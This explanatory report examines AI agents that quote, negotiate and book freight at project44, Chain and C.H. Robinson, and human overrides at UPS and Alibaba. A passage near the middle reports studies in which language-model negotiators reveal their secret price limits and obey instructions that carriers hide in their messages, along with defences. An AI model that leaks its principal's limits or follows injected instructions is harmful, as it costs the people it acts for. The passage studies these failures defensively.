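These tiers depend more on how well the shipper knows the carrier than on the size of the commitment. A renewal priced $40 too high per load costs an extra $10,000 over 250 loads, while the same mistake on a spot load costs $40. But the shipper already knows how the incumbent performs and can notice an expensive contract before all 250 loads have moved, whereas an unknown carrier can lose the first load it picks up. The software therefore needs a tight price limit for renewals and strict limits on which carriers it can book for spot loads.

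A customer can start by having the agent only make recommendations, then give it more authority as confidence grows, though project44 doesn't specify what evidence should justify the change. In May, project44 (2026) added Autopilot, which lets administrators set different rules for particular carriers, lanes and shipment types and send some of the work to a person. Administrators can also revise a workflow as a draft before it affects live shipments.

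#### What the 4.1% saving leaves out

project44 reports that early deployments cut freight spend by 4.1%. It doesn't disclose how many customers this covers, over what period, or what it compared their spending with. FreightWaves' *Project44 launches AI agent to automate freight procurement* repeats the figure without adding these details.

Suppose a shipper spent $10 million in the year before it adopted the agent and $9.59 million on the same freight in the year after. If market rates fell by 5%, the shipper would have paid about $9.5 million without the agent, so using it cost the shipper an extra $90,000. If market rates rose by 3%, the shipper would have paid $10.3 million without the agent, so using it saved 6.9%.

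The choice of lanes also affects the measured savings, because the agent looks for lanes where the shipper pays more than the market rate, and many of those rates would have come down at the next renewal anyway. A cheaper contract can also cost more overall if the carrier turns down loads and the shipper has to find replacements on the spot market. A better test would randomly assign comparable lanes to the agent or to staff, then compare the full cost, including rejected tenders and late deliveries.

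Pactum, which sells software that negotiates with suppliers, is an older example. One of its founders told Fortune (2021) that Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability from each supplier deal the software negotiated. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* puts Walmart's average savings from its negotiating chatbot at 7–10%. It also reports that the shipping company Maersk saved 7–8% on $1 billion of annual spending by using its chatbot, auctions and other automated methods. Maersk uses the chatbot mostly for inland transport, where it selects a supplier for a region in advance and lets the chatbot negotiate when it needs a truck. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, report that a person approves Maersk's final agreements, while Walmart lets AI settle replenishment terms for some low-margin items without approval. Smaller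 suppliers had usually received standard terms that they couldn't negotiate, so some of Walmart's gain may come from negotiating with them at all. Freight brokers have less to gain from this because they already bargain over individual loads.

### One load, three outcomes

Suppose a broker has a truckload of small appliances worth $60,000 to move from Memphis to Charlotte, and the shipper will pay $2,400. The broker gives its software a floor of $2,000, a target of $2,120, a ceiling of $2,200 and a list of 12 approved carriers.

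Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, offer a formula for the bargaining. Two of the three work at the freight company Transportation Insight / NTG. With T rounds available, the broker's offer in round t is

offer = floor + (t/T)^(1/β) × (target − floor), where β = 3 / spread.

The spread is the gap between floor and target as a percentage of the floor. Here the spread is 6%, so β is 0.5 and the exponent is 2. Over ten rounds, the software offers $2,030 in round 5, about $2,077 in round 8 and $2,120 in round 10. If the spread were 1%, the software's offer would cover almost four fifths of the gap by round 5, because a few dollars matter less than finding a truck.

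In this design, the software accepts a carrier's price once that price is no higher than its own next offer, so it normally pays no more than the target. After round 10, the imaginary broker also lets the software accept the best price up to the ceiling if the carrier is on the list.

| Best offer after round 10 | Carrier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $2,150 | Approved | The software books it |
| $2,260 | Approved | It escalates on price |
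| $2,050 | Not on the list | It escalates on carrier |

In the first case, the software sends the tender, records the booking and leaves the broker with $250. The price is above the target, but by too little to justify interrupting anyone.

In the second case, the offer is $60 over the ceiling. An employee can accept it and keep $140, call other carriers, or wait for a better offer if pickup is still a day away. The software needs to escalate early enough that the employee still has these options.

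The third offer is the cheapest, $100 below the first, but the software can't accept it. With $60,000 of goods on the truck, an extra 0.17% chance of losing the load would cancel the saving. The choice of carrier can also expose a broker to legal claims, the issue in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport*. An employee therefore checks the carrier's record while the software keeps negotiating with approved carriers. The software must not tender the load to any of them until the employee has released it, or the broker could end up with two trucks for one load.

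Nguyen and colleagues tested their formula in 21,000 simulated negotiations, in which target rates changed partway through. Of these, 65.1% ended in agreement, so a broker that escalated every failure would send about a third of its loads to staff. Cooperative carriers always reached a deal, but those programmed to hold firm did so only 4.6% of the time. The simulation used five types of carrier in equal numbers, and a real broker's mix will differ.

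In a smaller comparison, a language model that set its own prices agreed on 69.6% of loads, against 64.4% for the formula, a difference that could be due to chance. When deals closed, the formula kept 69% of the range between floor and ceiling for the broker and the model kept 64%, a difference that would be about $10 on the Memphis load. But the model closed many more deals with stubborn carriers, which probably lowered its average. The formula's clearer advantage is that it never withdrew an earlier, higher offer, while the model did so 2.64 times per negotiation on average, which carriers may see as bad faith.

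### Small overpayments that each pass

The software can pay up to $80 above the target on every load without anyone noticing, because rate thresholds for individual loads don't catch this.

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), AI agents traded consumer products with each other. Weaker models paid roughly 2% more than a strong model facing the same seller. On a $2,120 load, 2% is about $42, well within the allowance. Over 10,000 such loads, the broker would overpay by $424,000 without any escalation. The models are now old, so the exact percentage matters less than how easily a small, repeated overpayment can stay within a per-load limit.

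A generous ceiling can also weaken bargaining. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with higher budgets tended to accept a price as soon as it was within budget, and their average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller than that of buyers with the lowest budgets. Part of this gap arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price must get a discount to stay within it. Still, it makes sense to give the negotiating software a target and enforce the ceiling with a separate check.

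A cumulative limit caps the total paid above target over a period. If the broker allows $1,500 a week on the Memphis lane and the software pays $30 above target on each load, it reaches the limit at the 50th load. After that, it can book only at or below the target and must escalate any load that would cost more. The broker should count overpayments separately from savings, or savings on easy loads will hide growing overpayments on others. A second total for each carrier would show whether one regularly gets more than the others.

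The target must also be set independently of the software's own recent bookings. If the broker resets it each week to the average price paid, and the software always pays 2% above target, the target will be 22% higher after ten weeks, even though the recorded overpayment will be only 2% each week.

When prices rise across the whole market, a cumulative limit would send hundreds of ordinary loads to staff at once. Nguyen and colleagues cite a day in 2026 when diesel futures rose 14% after shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped. In such cases, it would be faster for one person to review the new market rates and raise the targets for all the loads.

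Software that books many loads can also send too many of them to the same carrier. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated 50 shippers that used language models to choose among 20 carriers for 30 days. On the first day, as many as 76% of requests went to one carrier. Each choice looked reasonable, but the carrier couldn't serve them all, and its price rose. Capacity limits and higher prices then spread the loads out, but left the shippers somewhat worse off. All the shippers used the same prompt template, so this is close to a worst case. Showing them each carrier's remaining capacity cut concentration by a third and doubled their gains. A firm with many loads could therefore cap the share its software gives to any one carrier and provide the software with each carrier's remaining capacity.

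### Carriers may learn the ceiling

A carrier that can work out the highest price the software will accept has little reason to take less. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, simulated 3,000 negotiations by buyers with secret limits between $2,000 and $8,000. Prediction models used the pattern of offers to estimate the limit to within $300 about 82–83% of the time. Adding random variation to the offers reduced that success rate to 33–40%, but it also reduced the share of negotiations that reached a deal from 97% to 90%. The models had been trained on offers without the random variation, so an opponent with time to adapt might do better.

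Rani's buyers raised their offers all the way to their limits, which made the limits easier to infer. Under Nguyen and colleagues' formula, offers approach the target, so they reveal little about the ceiling. The extra rule after round 10 is the weak point in the Memphis example, because a carrier that holds out every week can learn that it can get $2,190 but not $2,210. The broker can make this harder by varying the ceiling from load to load and limiting how often the same carrier gets more than the target.

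A language model may also simply state the limit. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models that negotiated for consumers. They disclosed the limit in 2% to 80% of episodes, depending on the model. When the limit was disclosed, the simulated opponent offered exactly that amount. One sentence disclosing the limit reduced a rule-based negotiator's gain from 70% of what was achievable to zero.

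That opponent was harsher than many AI negotiators. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that language models can work out what the other side wants but don't reliably use it to get a better deal. But when the carrier's dispatcher is a person, they will know to push for a higher rate if a message reveals that the broker can pay up to $2,200.

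The simplest defence is to keep the ceiling out of the language model's instructions. In Nguyen and colleagues' design, the formula sets the price and the model only writes the message around it. This also helps against prompt injection, where a carrier hides an instruction to the AI in its message. The models in Liu's test followed such instructions in 5–57% of the episodes that contained them. A hidden instruction to accept $3,000 can't change a price the model doesn't control. The software still has to read the carrier's price from the email, so it should ask the carrier to confirm the amount before it sends the tender.

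However, hard limits don't make a poor negotiator good. Liu tried a guard in the code on only one model, and it didn't substantially raise the share of episodes with the right outcome and no breach of duty.

### Impostors with a real carrier's name

A thief can pose as a legitimate carrier, win a load and drive away with it. Checking the carrier's licence and insurance may not help, because the real carrier has both. A list of approved carriers has the same weakness if the software matches only the name or registration number.

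Coomes argues that brokers reduce their exposure to fraud by giving more freight to carriers they already know. This works only if the broker knows it is dealing with the same people as before. Suppose the $2,150 offer for the Memphis load uses an approved carrier's name but comes from a new email address. The software should escalate it to an employee even though the price and the name both pass. The employee can then call the number already on file, not the one in the message.

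The same check should apply when a carrier changes its bank details or asks to send a different company's truck. The check will delay some honest carriers that have changed their email provider. With $60,000 of goods per load, a five-minute call that costs $5 pays for itself if it prevents one theft in 12,000 loads. The broker should also prevent the software from updating contact details on its own, because an impostor could otherwise change the record and then bid for a load.

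### Telling carriers they are dealing with software

According to Coomes, carriers contacted by Chain's agent "generally think they're dealing with the broker they've always dealt with". In October 2025, Chain (2025) announced an integration to automate phone calls with carriers, including booking calls. Coomes now says the company has avoided relying heavily on AI voice agents because many drivers prefer to talk to people. Email and text make it harder for carriers to tell the agent from a human broker.

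Telling carriers that they are negotiating with software could prevent misunderstandings. A dispatcher who writes "same arrangement as last time" may assume that someone at the brokerage remembers a promise about waiting fees. If the software agrees without a record of that promise, the two sides may have different deals in mind. A broker might object that the carrier gets the same rate and contract either way, and disclosure could encourage carriers to try tricks that work on software. Revilla and Saenz recommend safeguards that include an obligation to disclose AI use, especially between businesses, where the legal requirements may be less clear.

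Walmart's experience suggests that companies can be open about using negotiation software without driving suppliers away. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that 83% of suppliers surveyed after using Walmart's chatbot liked being able to make a counteroffer. But most of the smaller suppliers were negotiating with Walmart for the first time. Truckers are used to bargaining with a person and may be less impressed. A broker could try opening with a short notice that software is handling the load, along with the name and number of an employee who can take over.

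## C.H. Robinson: AI agents running shipments from quote to invoice

C.H. Robinson, one of the world's largest logistics providers, builds its own AI agents and runs them on its customers' freight, whereas Chain and project44 sell theirs to other firms. C.H. Robinson contracts carriers to move goods by truck, ship, plane and rail. The company's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, lists revenue of $16.2 billion and about 37 million shipments for 2025. The company plans to buy RXO, a rival broker, according to Fisher (2026) in *C.H. Robinson’s $5.8B RXO acquisition aims to lead freight consolidation*.

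C.H. Robinson built its first agents in 2023. It reported more than 30 in January 2026 and hundreds by May, but the number depends on what counts as one agent. According to C.H. Robinson, one agent prices five kinds of trucking, while a single task in ocean shipping can require more than a dozen agents.

### Account teams set the rules and agents apply them

Slides C.H. Robinson presented in May 2026 show a similar division of work for several tasks. The account team, which looks after a customer, decides in advance how the software should treat that customer's freight. AI agents then handle the individual requests.

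| Task | What the account team sets | What the agent decides | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price quote by email | A pricing strategy | The price, which it emails to the customer | 32 seconds |
| Order entry | An order-creation model | What the customer's email means | 90 seconds |
| Appointment | A model for each location | Which time to request | 1 minute |
| Carrier assignment | Not disclosed | Which carrier gets the load | Not disclosed |

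Nobody approves a quote before the customer receives it. The account team gives feedback afterwards, which can improve later quotes but can't undo one that a customer has accepted. If the agent quotes $2,400 for a load and the cheapest suitable truck costs $2,500, the broker loses $100 or has to ask the customer for more.

One reason to let the agent quote without human approval is that staff could not keep up with requests. In FreightWaves' *How is C.H. Robinson using AI* (2026), chief financial officer Damon Lee says the North American trucking division receives about 600,000 quote requests a year. Staff used to answer 60–65% of them, taking 17 to 20 minutes each, and the other 210,000 to 240,000 got a late answer or none. The agent now answers every request. Requiring approval for every quote would bring back much of that backlog.

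A second agent changes the pricing strategy itself. Lee describes setting a strategy at 8:00 on a Monday morning, testing it by 8:05 and changing it two minutes later if it brings in too little freight or profit. The strategy can change hundreds of times a day, whereas staff might have left it unchanged for 30 or 90 days. The account team's strategy is therefore closer to a starting point than a limit, and Lee doesn't say how far the agent may move from it. Small changes can add up, as small overpayments do, so the total change in a day needs a hard limit too.

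The agent that enters orders doesn't commit anyone to a price, but its mistakes carry over into later steps. A pickup date of 6/3 in an email means June 3 to an American and March 6 to most Europeans. If the agent enters the wrong date, other agents will request an appointment and look for a truck on that day. Supply Chain Dive reports that a complex emailed order used to take as long as four hours to process, so the agent could ask the customer to confirm the details and still save most of that time.

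The appointment agent has a built-in check because the warehouse must confirm the time. After that, the load appears on the board where carriers look for freight. But a warehouse can confirm a time that no driver can meet, such as 7 a.m. the next day at a site 700 miles away. This mistake causes the least disruption if it is caught before a carrier accepts the load and plans its week around the appointment.

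C.H. Robinson discloses least about carrier assignment. Its annual report lists service scores, available equipment and freight rates among the factors in choosing a carrier, and the slides include carrier assignment agents. Neither gives a maximum rate, a rule for carriers the company hasn't used before or the point at which an employee must approve the choice. Customers of Chain and project44 set their tightest limits on this decision. C.H. Robinson was the broker in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport*, the Supreme Court case about who is legally responsible for that choice.

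### Finding out what happened to a missed pickup

C.H. Robinson has published much more about how it handles missed LTL pickups. One LTL truck may carry freight from 20 shippers, and a delay at one stop can make the driver miss another. FreightWaves' *How C.H. Robinson is using AI to fix LTL’s missed pickup problem* describes three common causes: the goods weren't ready, the truck was late, or the driver collected the goods but the confirmation got lost between computer systems.

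The system works as follows:

1. It finds a shipment with no pickup confirmation.
2. One agent phones the carrier and asks whether the driver collected the goods.
3. If the driver did, the system adds the pickup time to the tracking record.
4. If the goods weren't ready, a second agent decides what to do next.
5. If the carrier's answer doesn't settle the matter, the case goes to a person.

Before this, employees checked carriers' websites, made the calls, recorded the answers and notified customers. When they couldn't find out what had happened, they tendered the load again, and the carrier often sent a truck for goods that another driver had already picked up or that still weren't ready.

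Suppose a pallet in Columbus has no confirmation, and there is an even chance that it is still on the dock, ready to go. A wasted trip costs $80 and an extra day's delay costs $240. Sending a truck therefore has an expected cost of $40 and waiting has an expected cost of $120, so the employee sends the truck. A phone call that settles the question would save the $40 and cost only $10, even if it took an employee 20 minutes at $30 an hour. But it is hard for employees to make hundreds of these calls before carriers plan the next day's routes. C.H. Robinson's agents can make 100 calls and 100 decisions at once, so the information from these calls may explain more of the improvement than the second agent's judgment does.

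#### The reported savings

In January 2026, C.H. Robinson reported that it had automated 95% of checks on missed pickups, saving more than 350 hours of work a day. Freight moves up to a day sooner, and unnecessary return trips have fallen by 42%.

The 95% figure is the share of checks that software carries out, not how often it reaches the right decision. An automated call can also leave a case for an employee to handle, so people may still handle more than 5% of missed pickups. The company doesn't give the period or the number of trips behind the 42% reduction. Some of that reduction may come from the carriers' own changes, because the company also sends them daily data on missed pickups, which they use to improve schedules and find problems at particular terminals.

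#### Two ways to be wrong

If the second agent sends a truck when there is nothing to collect, the carrier loses time and space on its route, and other shippers whose freight was due on the same truck may face delays. C.H. Robinson's own costs understate this damage, so a rule based only on them would send too many trucks.

The opposite mistake may go unnoticed for longer. If a carrier's clerk reads out the status of the wrong shipment, the system records a pickup that never happened. The pallet stays on the dock, and nobody looks for it until the customer asks why it hasn't arrived. The system could catch this by reopening any case where the carrier's terminal hasn't scanned the goods by the next morning.

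Either mistake usually costs far less than losing a full truckload, and waiting for approval could use up the time left to arrange another pickup. Missed pickups are therefore a good candidate for a high autonomy tier, with people handling the unclear answers.

### What the 92% figure covers

C.H. Robinson's broadest claim is about the Lean AI Planner, which it introduced in 2025 to coordinate its agents across a whole shipment. C.H. Robinson (2026) announced that its technology was "autonomously handling" 92% of its 4PL shipments worldwide, from order creation to carrier payment. A 4PL, or fourth-party logistics provider, runs a shipper's transport operation, including the carriers and other logistics firms involved.

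In FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson’s next AI step*, Jordan Kass, who runs the Managed Solutions division, applies the figure only to that division's 4PL customers, which leaves out most of the company's business. The main trucking brokerage is due to get the Planner later. Managed Solutions earned $32.5 million in adjusted gross profit (roughly revenue minus payments to carriers and suppliers) in the second quarter of 2026, or 4.4% of the company's total. Its share of shipments may be larger, because it often earns a fee instead of a margin on the freight, but C.H. Robinson doesn't disclose how many 4PL shipments it handles.

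Unlike an ordinary broker, Managed Solutions often acts as the shipper's agent. The carrier's contract is then typically with the shipper, so a bad tender commits the shipper's money. Tendering may also be easier to automate if the shipper has already approved the carriers and agreed to the rates.

C.H. Robinson's *Lean AI supply chain orchestration* lists eight stages: planning, routing, tendering, tracking, exceptions, delivery, documents and settlement. The 92% includes difficult cases, such as changed orders and disrupted routes. But the company doesn't define "autonomously" or say whether a shipment still counts if a person approved a step, corrected a document or phoned a carrier. On its *Lean AI Planner* product page, the company promises execution "without manual intervention" and also describes AI agents and logistics professionals working together.

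The meaning of the 92% figure depends heavily on what is counted. If 92% of shipments pass through all eight stages without human help, and problems at each stage are independent, each stage must run unaided about 99% of the time. If software instead completes 92% of the stages, only about 51% of shipments go through untouched. If the Planner coordinates 92% of shipments and people step in whenever needed, the figure is compatible with any amount of human involvement. Kingsgate's 84% is lower and covers only the work after booking, but it refers specifically to loads with no human involvement.

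A customer would also need to know which loads make up the other 8%. They could be the most valuable loads, which the company deliberately sends to people, or the loads that the software failed to complete. The first would be a sign of a working autonomy envelope. C.H. Robinson doesn't report which it is, or compare late deliveries and costs between these loads and the rest.

#### An agent that redesigns the shipping plan

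In 2026 the company added the Lean AI Engineer, which studies a customer's supply chain and looks for improvements. An assessment takes it 25 to 30 minutes, while C.H. Robinson says the same work typically takes people up to four weeks. One customer learned that shipping once a week would cut its loads by 17% across 20 locations and save more than $1 million a year.

That saving may exclude costs elsewhere in the customer's business. A factory that receives parts once a week has to store more of them, and one late truck can stop production. Someone at the customer's company should therefore approve the change. C.H. Robinson mostly describes the Engineer's output as recommendations, which fits this tier. But Kass also says the Engineer "adapts logic" and influences the Planner's future decisions. If it can change the Planner's rules without approval, a small error in one rule could affect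 thousands of shipments, so those changes need their own limits.

### Expansion by customer and region

C.H. Robinson rolled out its agents in stages. The missed-pickup agents started with the small and midsize businesses that use its Freightquote platform, where a mistake was less likely to disrupt a very large account. The company released the quoting and booking agents for international freight region by region.

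| Agents | First use | Later expansion | Plans as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed LTL pickups | Small and midsize Freightquote customers | Other LTL customers from July 2025; more than 11,000 customers by January 2026 | None given |
| Ocean and air quotes | 2025: ocean freight that fills part of a container, for US and Canadian customers | Full containers and air freight; Mexico, Europe, Latin America and Oceania; a pilot in China | Southeast Asia, India, the Middle East and Africa by the end of 2026 |
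| Ocean booking | August 2026: China | None yet | The rest of Asia by the end of 2026, then worldwide in early 2027 |

China was the first region where C.H. Robinson used AI for booking, but AI quoting there was still only a pilot. A single autonomy setting for China would therefore have been too loose for one task or too strict for the other. The company doesn't explain why it began booking there first. Customers request quotes, but their suppliers make the bookings, and one customer may have 50 suppliers, so it makes sense to start booking where many suppliers are.

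Local knowledge also matters more for ocean freight than for an ordinary truckload. To price a shipment from Shanghai, an agent has to work out which of two ports the customer means and account for the different fees at the 43 terminals. Another agent checks terminal websites daily for changes. An agent that prices Chicago freight well could still lose money in Shanghai if its fee data were a week old.

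The quoting agents have produced more than 80,000 quotes for over 3,600 customers. An ocean quote that used to take two or three days now takes two or three minutes. Ten years of digital forms and data links had automated only about 5% of ocean and air bookings.

Customs work has changed less. Agents sort documents and extract data, and the system requests missing papers. This has cut the time spent by 23%. Licensed customs brokers still do the critical validation and compliance steps, where decisions have the greatest legal consequences.

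### Separating productivity from freight prices

C.H. Robinson credits much of its recent profit growth to Lean AI, its name for combining redesigned processes with AI. Freight prices rose sharply at the same time. The second-quarter figures below come from C.H. Robinson (2026) and the third-quarter figures from Zacks Equity Research's *C.H. Robinson (CHRW) Up 13.7% Since Last Earnings Report* (2026).

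| Change from a year earlier | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | +19.3% | +29.5% |
| North American truckload and LTL volume | +1.5% | +3.5% |
| Average headcount | −10.8% | −10.4% |
| Personnel expenses | +0.9% | +3.1% |
| Truckload rate per mile, charged to customers | +25.5% | +31.5% |
| Truckload cost per mile, paid to carriers | +29.0% | +33.5% |
| Adjusted gross profit | +6.5% | +14.5% |

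Revenue is a poor measure of what the agents achieved. Suppose a customer paid $2,000 for a trip in 2025 and the carrier received $1,740 of it. With the second quarter's increases, the customer pays $2,510 and the carrier receives about $2,245. The broker's revenue rises by $510, but the amount it keeps after paying the carrier rises by only about $5.

Shipments per employee are less affected by prices. In the second quarter, the North American trucking division handled 1.5% more volume with 11.6% fewer people, so volume per employee rose by about 15%. This is the best evidence that the company has automated a substantial amount of work, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI rather than simpler software, redesigned jobs or ordinary cost-cutting.

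The longer-run figure is harder to interpret. MarketBeat's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide Targets $300 Million in RXO Savings* reports a 65% improvement in productivity since the end of 2022 but does not define productivity. A freight boom was ending at that time, and the company's truckload gross profit fell by a third in 2023, which would have been a reason to cut staff even without AI. The sale of its European trucking business in February 2025 also contributed to some earlier reductions, such as the 10.8% fall in headcount that C.H. Robinson (2025) reported for the third quarter of that year. The sale does not affect the comparison in the table's 2026 figures because it came before both periods.

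Personnel expenses rose by about $3 million in the second quarter, mainly because of higher incentive pay, even though the company had 10.8% fewer employees. At the previous year's average cost per person, that reduction would have saved about $36 million.

Adjusted operating margin, the share of adjusted gross profit left after operating expenses, rose from 31.1% to 34.7% in the same quarter. The improvement depended on higher gross profit. With the quarter's actual expenses but gross profit at its 2025 level, the margin would have fallen to 30.4%. About three-quarters of the increase in gross profit came from LTL, where profit per order rose by 19.5% and volume by only 2%. In the third quarter the margin reached 36%, excluding some one-off charges, compared with 35.7% in the second quarter on a similar basis.

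AI may still account for some of the extra profit per order, because the pricing agents adjust to the market faster than staff could. But C.H. Robinson also credits stricter pricing discipline, and it hasn't published a comparison of similar loads priced by agents and by employees. Results vary from quarter to quarter. C.H. Robinson (2026) reported that operating income fell 0.7% in the first quarter of 2026, but rose 5.6% after adjustments.

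Claims expenses rose in both the second and third quarters. Poor carrier choices could be a cause, but so could larger court awards or more expensive repairs. To find out whether automation contributed, C.H. Robinson could compare claims per thousand loads on similar lanes for carriers chosen by AI agents and those chosen by employees.

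## UPS drivers and Alibaba packers: when people override the computer's plan

C.H. Robinson hasn't published a comparison of its agents' decisions with those of its employees, but UPS, Alibaba and a chain of car-parts stores have recorded what happened when they let employees depart from plans computed by older software. That software solved optimization problems instead of reading emails or negotiating rates, but employees could accept or replace its plan, just as a planner can when reviewing an AI agent's booking.

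### ORION and the routes drivers couldn't use

UPS's ORION (On Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation) sets the order of a driver's stops, typically 140 to 160 a day. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017), written entirely by UPS employees, describes its history. Before ORION, UPS engineers drew a base route, a fixed path through every street in an area, and drivers used their judgment to adapt it to the day's packages.

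The first version of ORION looked for the cheapest sequence of stops that met the promised delivery times. A test team followed its routes by car for several months and concluded that drivers couldn't use them. The routes changed from day to day, so a driver who had learned to avoid a school at closing time might arrive there just as the children came out. The software didn't account for the order of packages on the van's shelves, so drivers had to search longer at each stop. To save a trip, it also scheduled deliveries to businesses late in the day, when the driver had to visit anyway to collect packages, which left the businesses waiting all day. The map also had some customers in the wrong place.

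UPS stopped the tests and gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or drop it. Although the company had delivered packages for about a century, it had few written rules for what made a route good. The team therefore built routes by hand for one driver's area in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, and studied them. It decided to bring the base route back into the calculation. Delivery records gave the range of positions that each customer normally occupied in the route, and the software now added a penalty for leaving that range. In simplified form, ORION minimizes

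**route cost = driving and service + waiting + lateness + departures from customers' usual positions.**

Suppose a customer is normally between the 3rd and 10th stop, and the software adds $0.50 to the route's calculated cost for each place outside that range. Moving the customer to 14th adds $2, so the software does it only if the move saves more than $2 elsewhere. The usual order is therefore a preference rather than a hard limit. The team also added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets, because both make accidents more likely.

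At Christmas, when vans are very full, UPS's planners can narrow the ranges to keep drivers close to the base route. On congested routes, they can add a time buffer so that urgent packages arrive well before the deadline. Drivers kept some freedom too. Dataversity quotes Chuck Holland of UPS as saying that some drivers still beat ORION, and that the company encourages them "to do what they believe is right" when the algorithm isn't perfect.

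A driver can easily misjudge when to override the planned route. Jack Levis of UPS gave Predictive Analytics World the example of a route that skips a package for the house across the street. Delivering it now might save the driver a mile later in the day, but following the full route saves three miles overall. The driver can't easily work out how the change would affect the other 140 stops. According to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, drivers at the time saw only the delivery sequence on the road, although they could study a map at a kiosk before leaving. Drivers who don't know the reason for a strange instruction will find it hard to tell whether it is clever or a mistake.

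#### What UPS saved

ORION cost a total of $295 million to develop and deploy, and by December 2015 it had saved UPS $320 million. UPS expected that once all 55,000 US drivers used it, ORION would save $300–400 million and 100 million miles a year, or about seven miles per driver per working day. The expected fuel saving of 10 million gallons would be worth only $30 million at $3 a gallon, so most of the expected savings come from drivers' time.

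A finance group outside the project verified the savings. But Holland and colleagues report no randomized comparison, and the totals don't separate days when drivers followed the route from days when they changed it. The savings therefore support the case for computed routes but don't show whether UPS was right to let drivers depart from them. Holland and colleagues say that ORION adjusted the base route better than drivers did on average, but that some drivers could still do better than ORION.

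The original ORION did not change the route after the driver left in the morning. In January 2020, UPS announced a version that recalculates it during the day as traffic and pickups change. *UPS Orion AI*, an article from the routing-software vendor NextBillion.ai, reports that 97% of the ORION fleet had this version by 2021 and that it saved a further two to four miles per driver per day. The new version removes one advantage drivers had over the software, because the morning plan couldn't account for a crash at noon. But it could also bring back a problem from the first tests, since the packages are still shelved in the order of the morning route.

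### Amazon's competition to copy its drivers

UPS spent months gathering its drivers' knowledge by hand. In 2021, Amazon and the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics held a competition to learn such knowledge from data. They released past routes by experienced drivers, including 6,112 for training and 3,072 for testing. According to *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022), 229 research teams entered and 48 qualified to submit a final model. The organizers scored each model on how closely it matched the drivers' actual sequence of stops, rather than on how short its routes were, according to *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021).

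This scoring treats a departure from the shortest route as a possible sign of knowledge. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) lists some of what experienced drivers take into account, such as good parking spots, narrow streets and slow traffic. Much of their behaviour follows a simple pattern, in which they tend to finish one zone before starting the next, even when the nearest stop is across the boundary. *Learn Global and Optimize Local* (2021) found that software can feasibly learn such patterns for zones but not for individual stops. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) turned the zone patterns into rules that a person can read, and these predicted new routes better than a model that learned only the travel costs between pairs of places. A planner can also spot a readable rule that makes no sense and remove it.

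However, Amazon didn't release the routes its software had originally proposed, so the contestants could see where each driver went but not where the driver had departed from the plan. Some of the zone order may therefore come from Amazon's algorithm, with drivers changing only the details.

Copying drivers can also mean copying their inefficiencies. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticizes the competition for leaving out the route's efficiency. In one example, Amazon's route took 177 minutes of travel, and the fastest route with the same kind of zones took 172. A compromise that stayed similar to Amazon's route took 174.5. The extra five minutes would be worthwhile if they led to a parking space that saved ten minutes of walking, but travel times alone can't show whether they did.

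Drivers probably leave some recommended routes for comfort. Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, recorded 65 trips by 17 navigation app users who didn't drive for a living. The drivers left the recommended route on 53 of the trips. They complained of unfamiliar or seemingly unsuitable roads and advice that lacked local context. Yet they chose the recommended route when the trip was urgent, which suggests they often believed it was faster but preferred a road they knew. A model trained on such trips will learn the preference for familiar roads along with the local knowledge.

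### Packers who reach for a bigger box

At Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm chooses the box for each package and the order in which packers should put the items in, aiming to leave as little empty space as possible. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by switching to a larger box. Overall, the departures increased packing time.

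Sun and colleagues give two reasons why packers depart from the algorithm's instructions. Sometimes the packer has information that the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution. For example, a soft toy might fold flat, or a bottle might have a label requiring it to stay upright. In other cases the instructions are correct but hard to carry out. Seven oddly shaped items may fit into the small box in only one arrangement, and a packer who can't find it fetches a larger box. People also often prefer simple plans. When offered two equally good ways to pack items into bins, they tend to choose the one that looks more orderly and is closer to a simple rule of thumb.

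The researchers changed the algorithm instead of trying to change the packers. They used machine learning to predict which orders would make a packer switch to a larger box, and the new algorithm assigns those orders a larger box from the start. Olin Blog's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* describes them as the orders that will confuse workers. The larger box can use more cardboard, but it saves the time a packer would lose on a failed attempt.

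A simple version of the trade-off shows when this pays. Let s be the chance that the packer will switch, w the cost of the time lost in switching, and m the extra cost of the larger box. Prescribing the larger box from the start saves w if the packer would have switched and wastes m otherwise. It is worthwhile when

s × w > (1 − s) × m, or equivalently when **s > m / (m + w)**.

If switching to a larger box wastes five cents of labour and the box itself costs two cents more, the software should prescribe the larger box whenever the chance of a switch exceeds about 29%, even though the small box would be cheaper if the packer used it.

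#### The experiment

The test ran from August 27 to September 9, 2018, and covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022, *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*). The researchers randomly assigned each order to the old algorithm or the new one, so differences between busy and quiet days, or between fast and slow packers, should largely cancel out. They then compared the "targeted" packages, those where the model predicted a switch.

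| Targeted packages | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Packers switched to a larger box | 29.5% | 23.8% |
| Average packing time | Baseline | 4.5% shorter |

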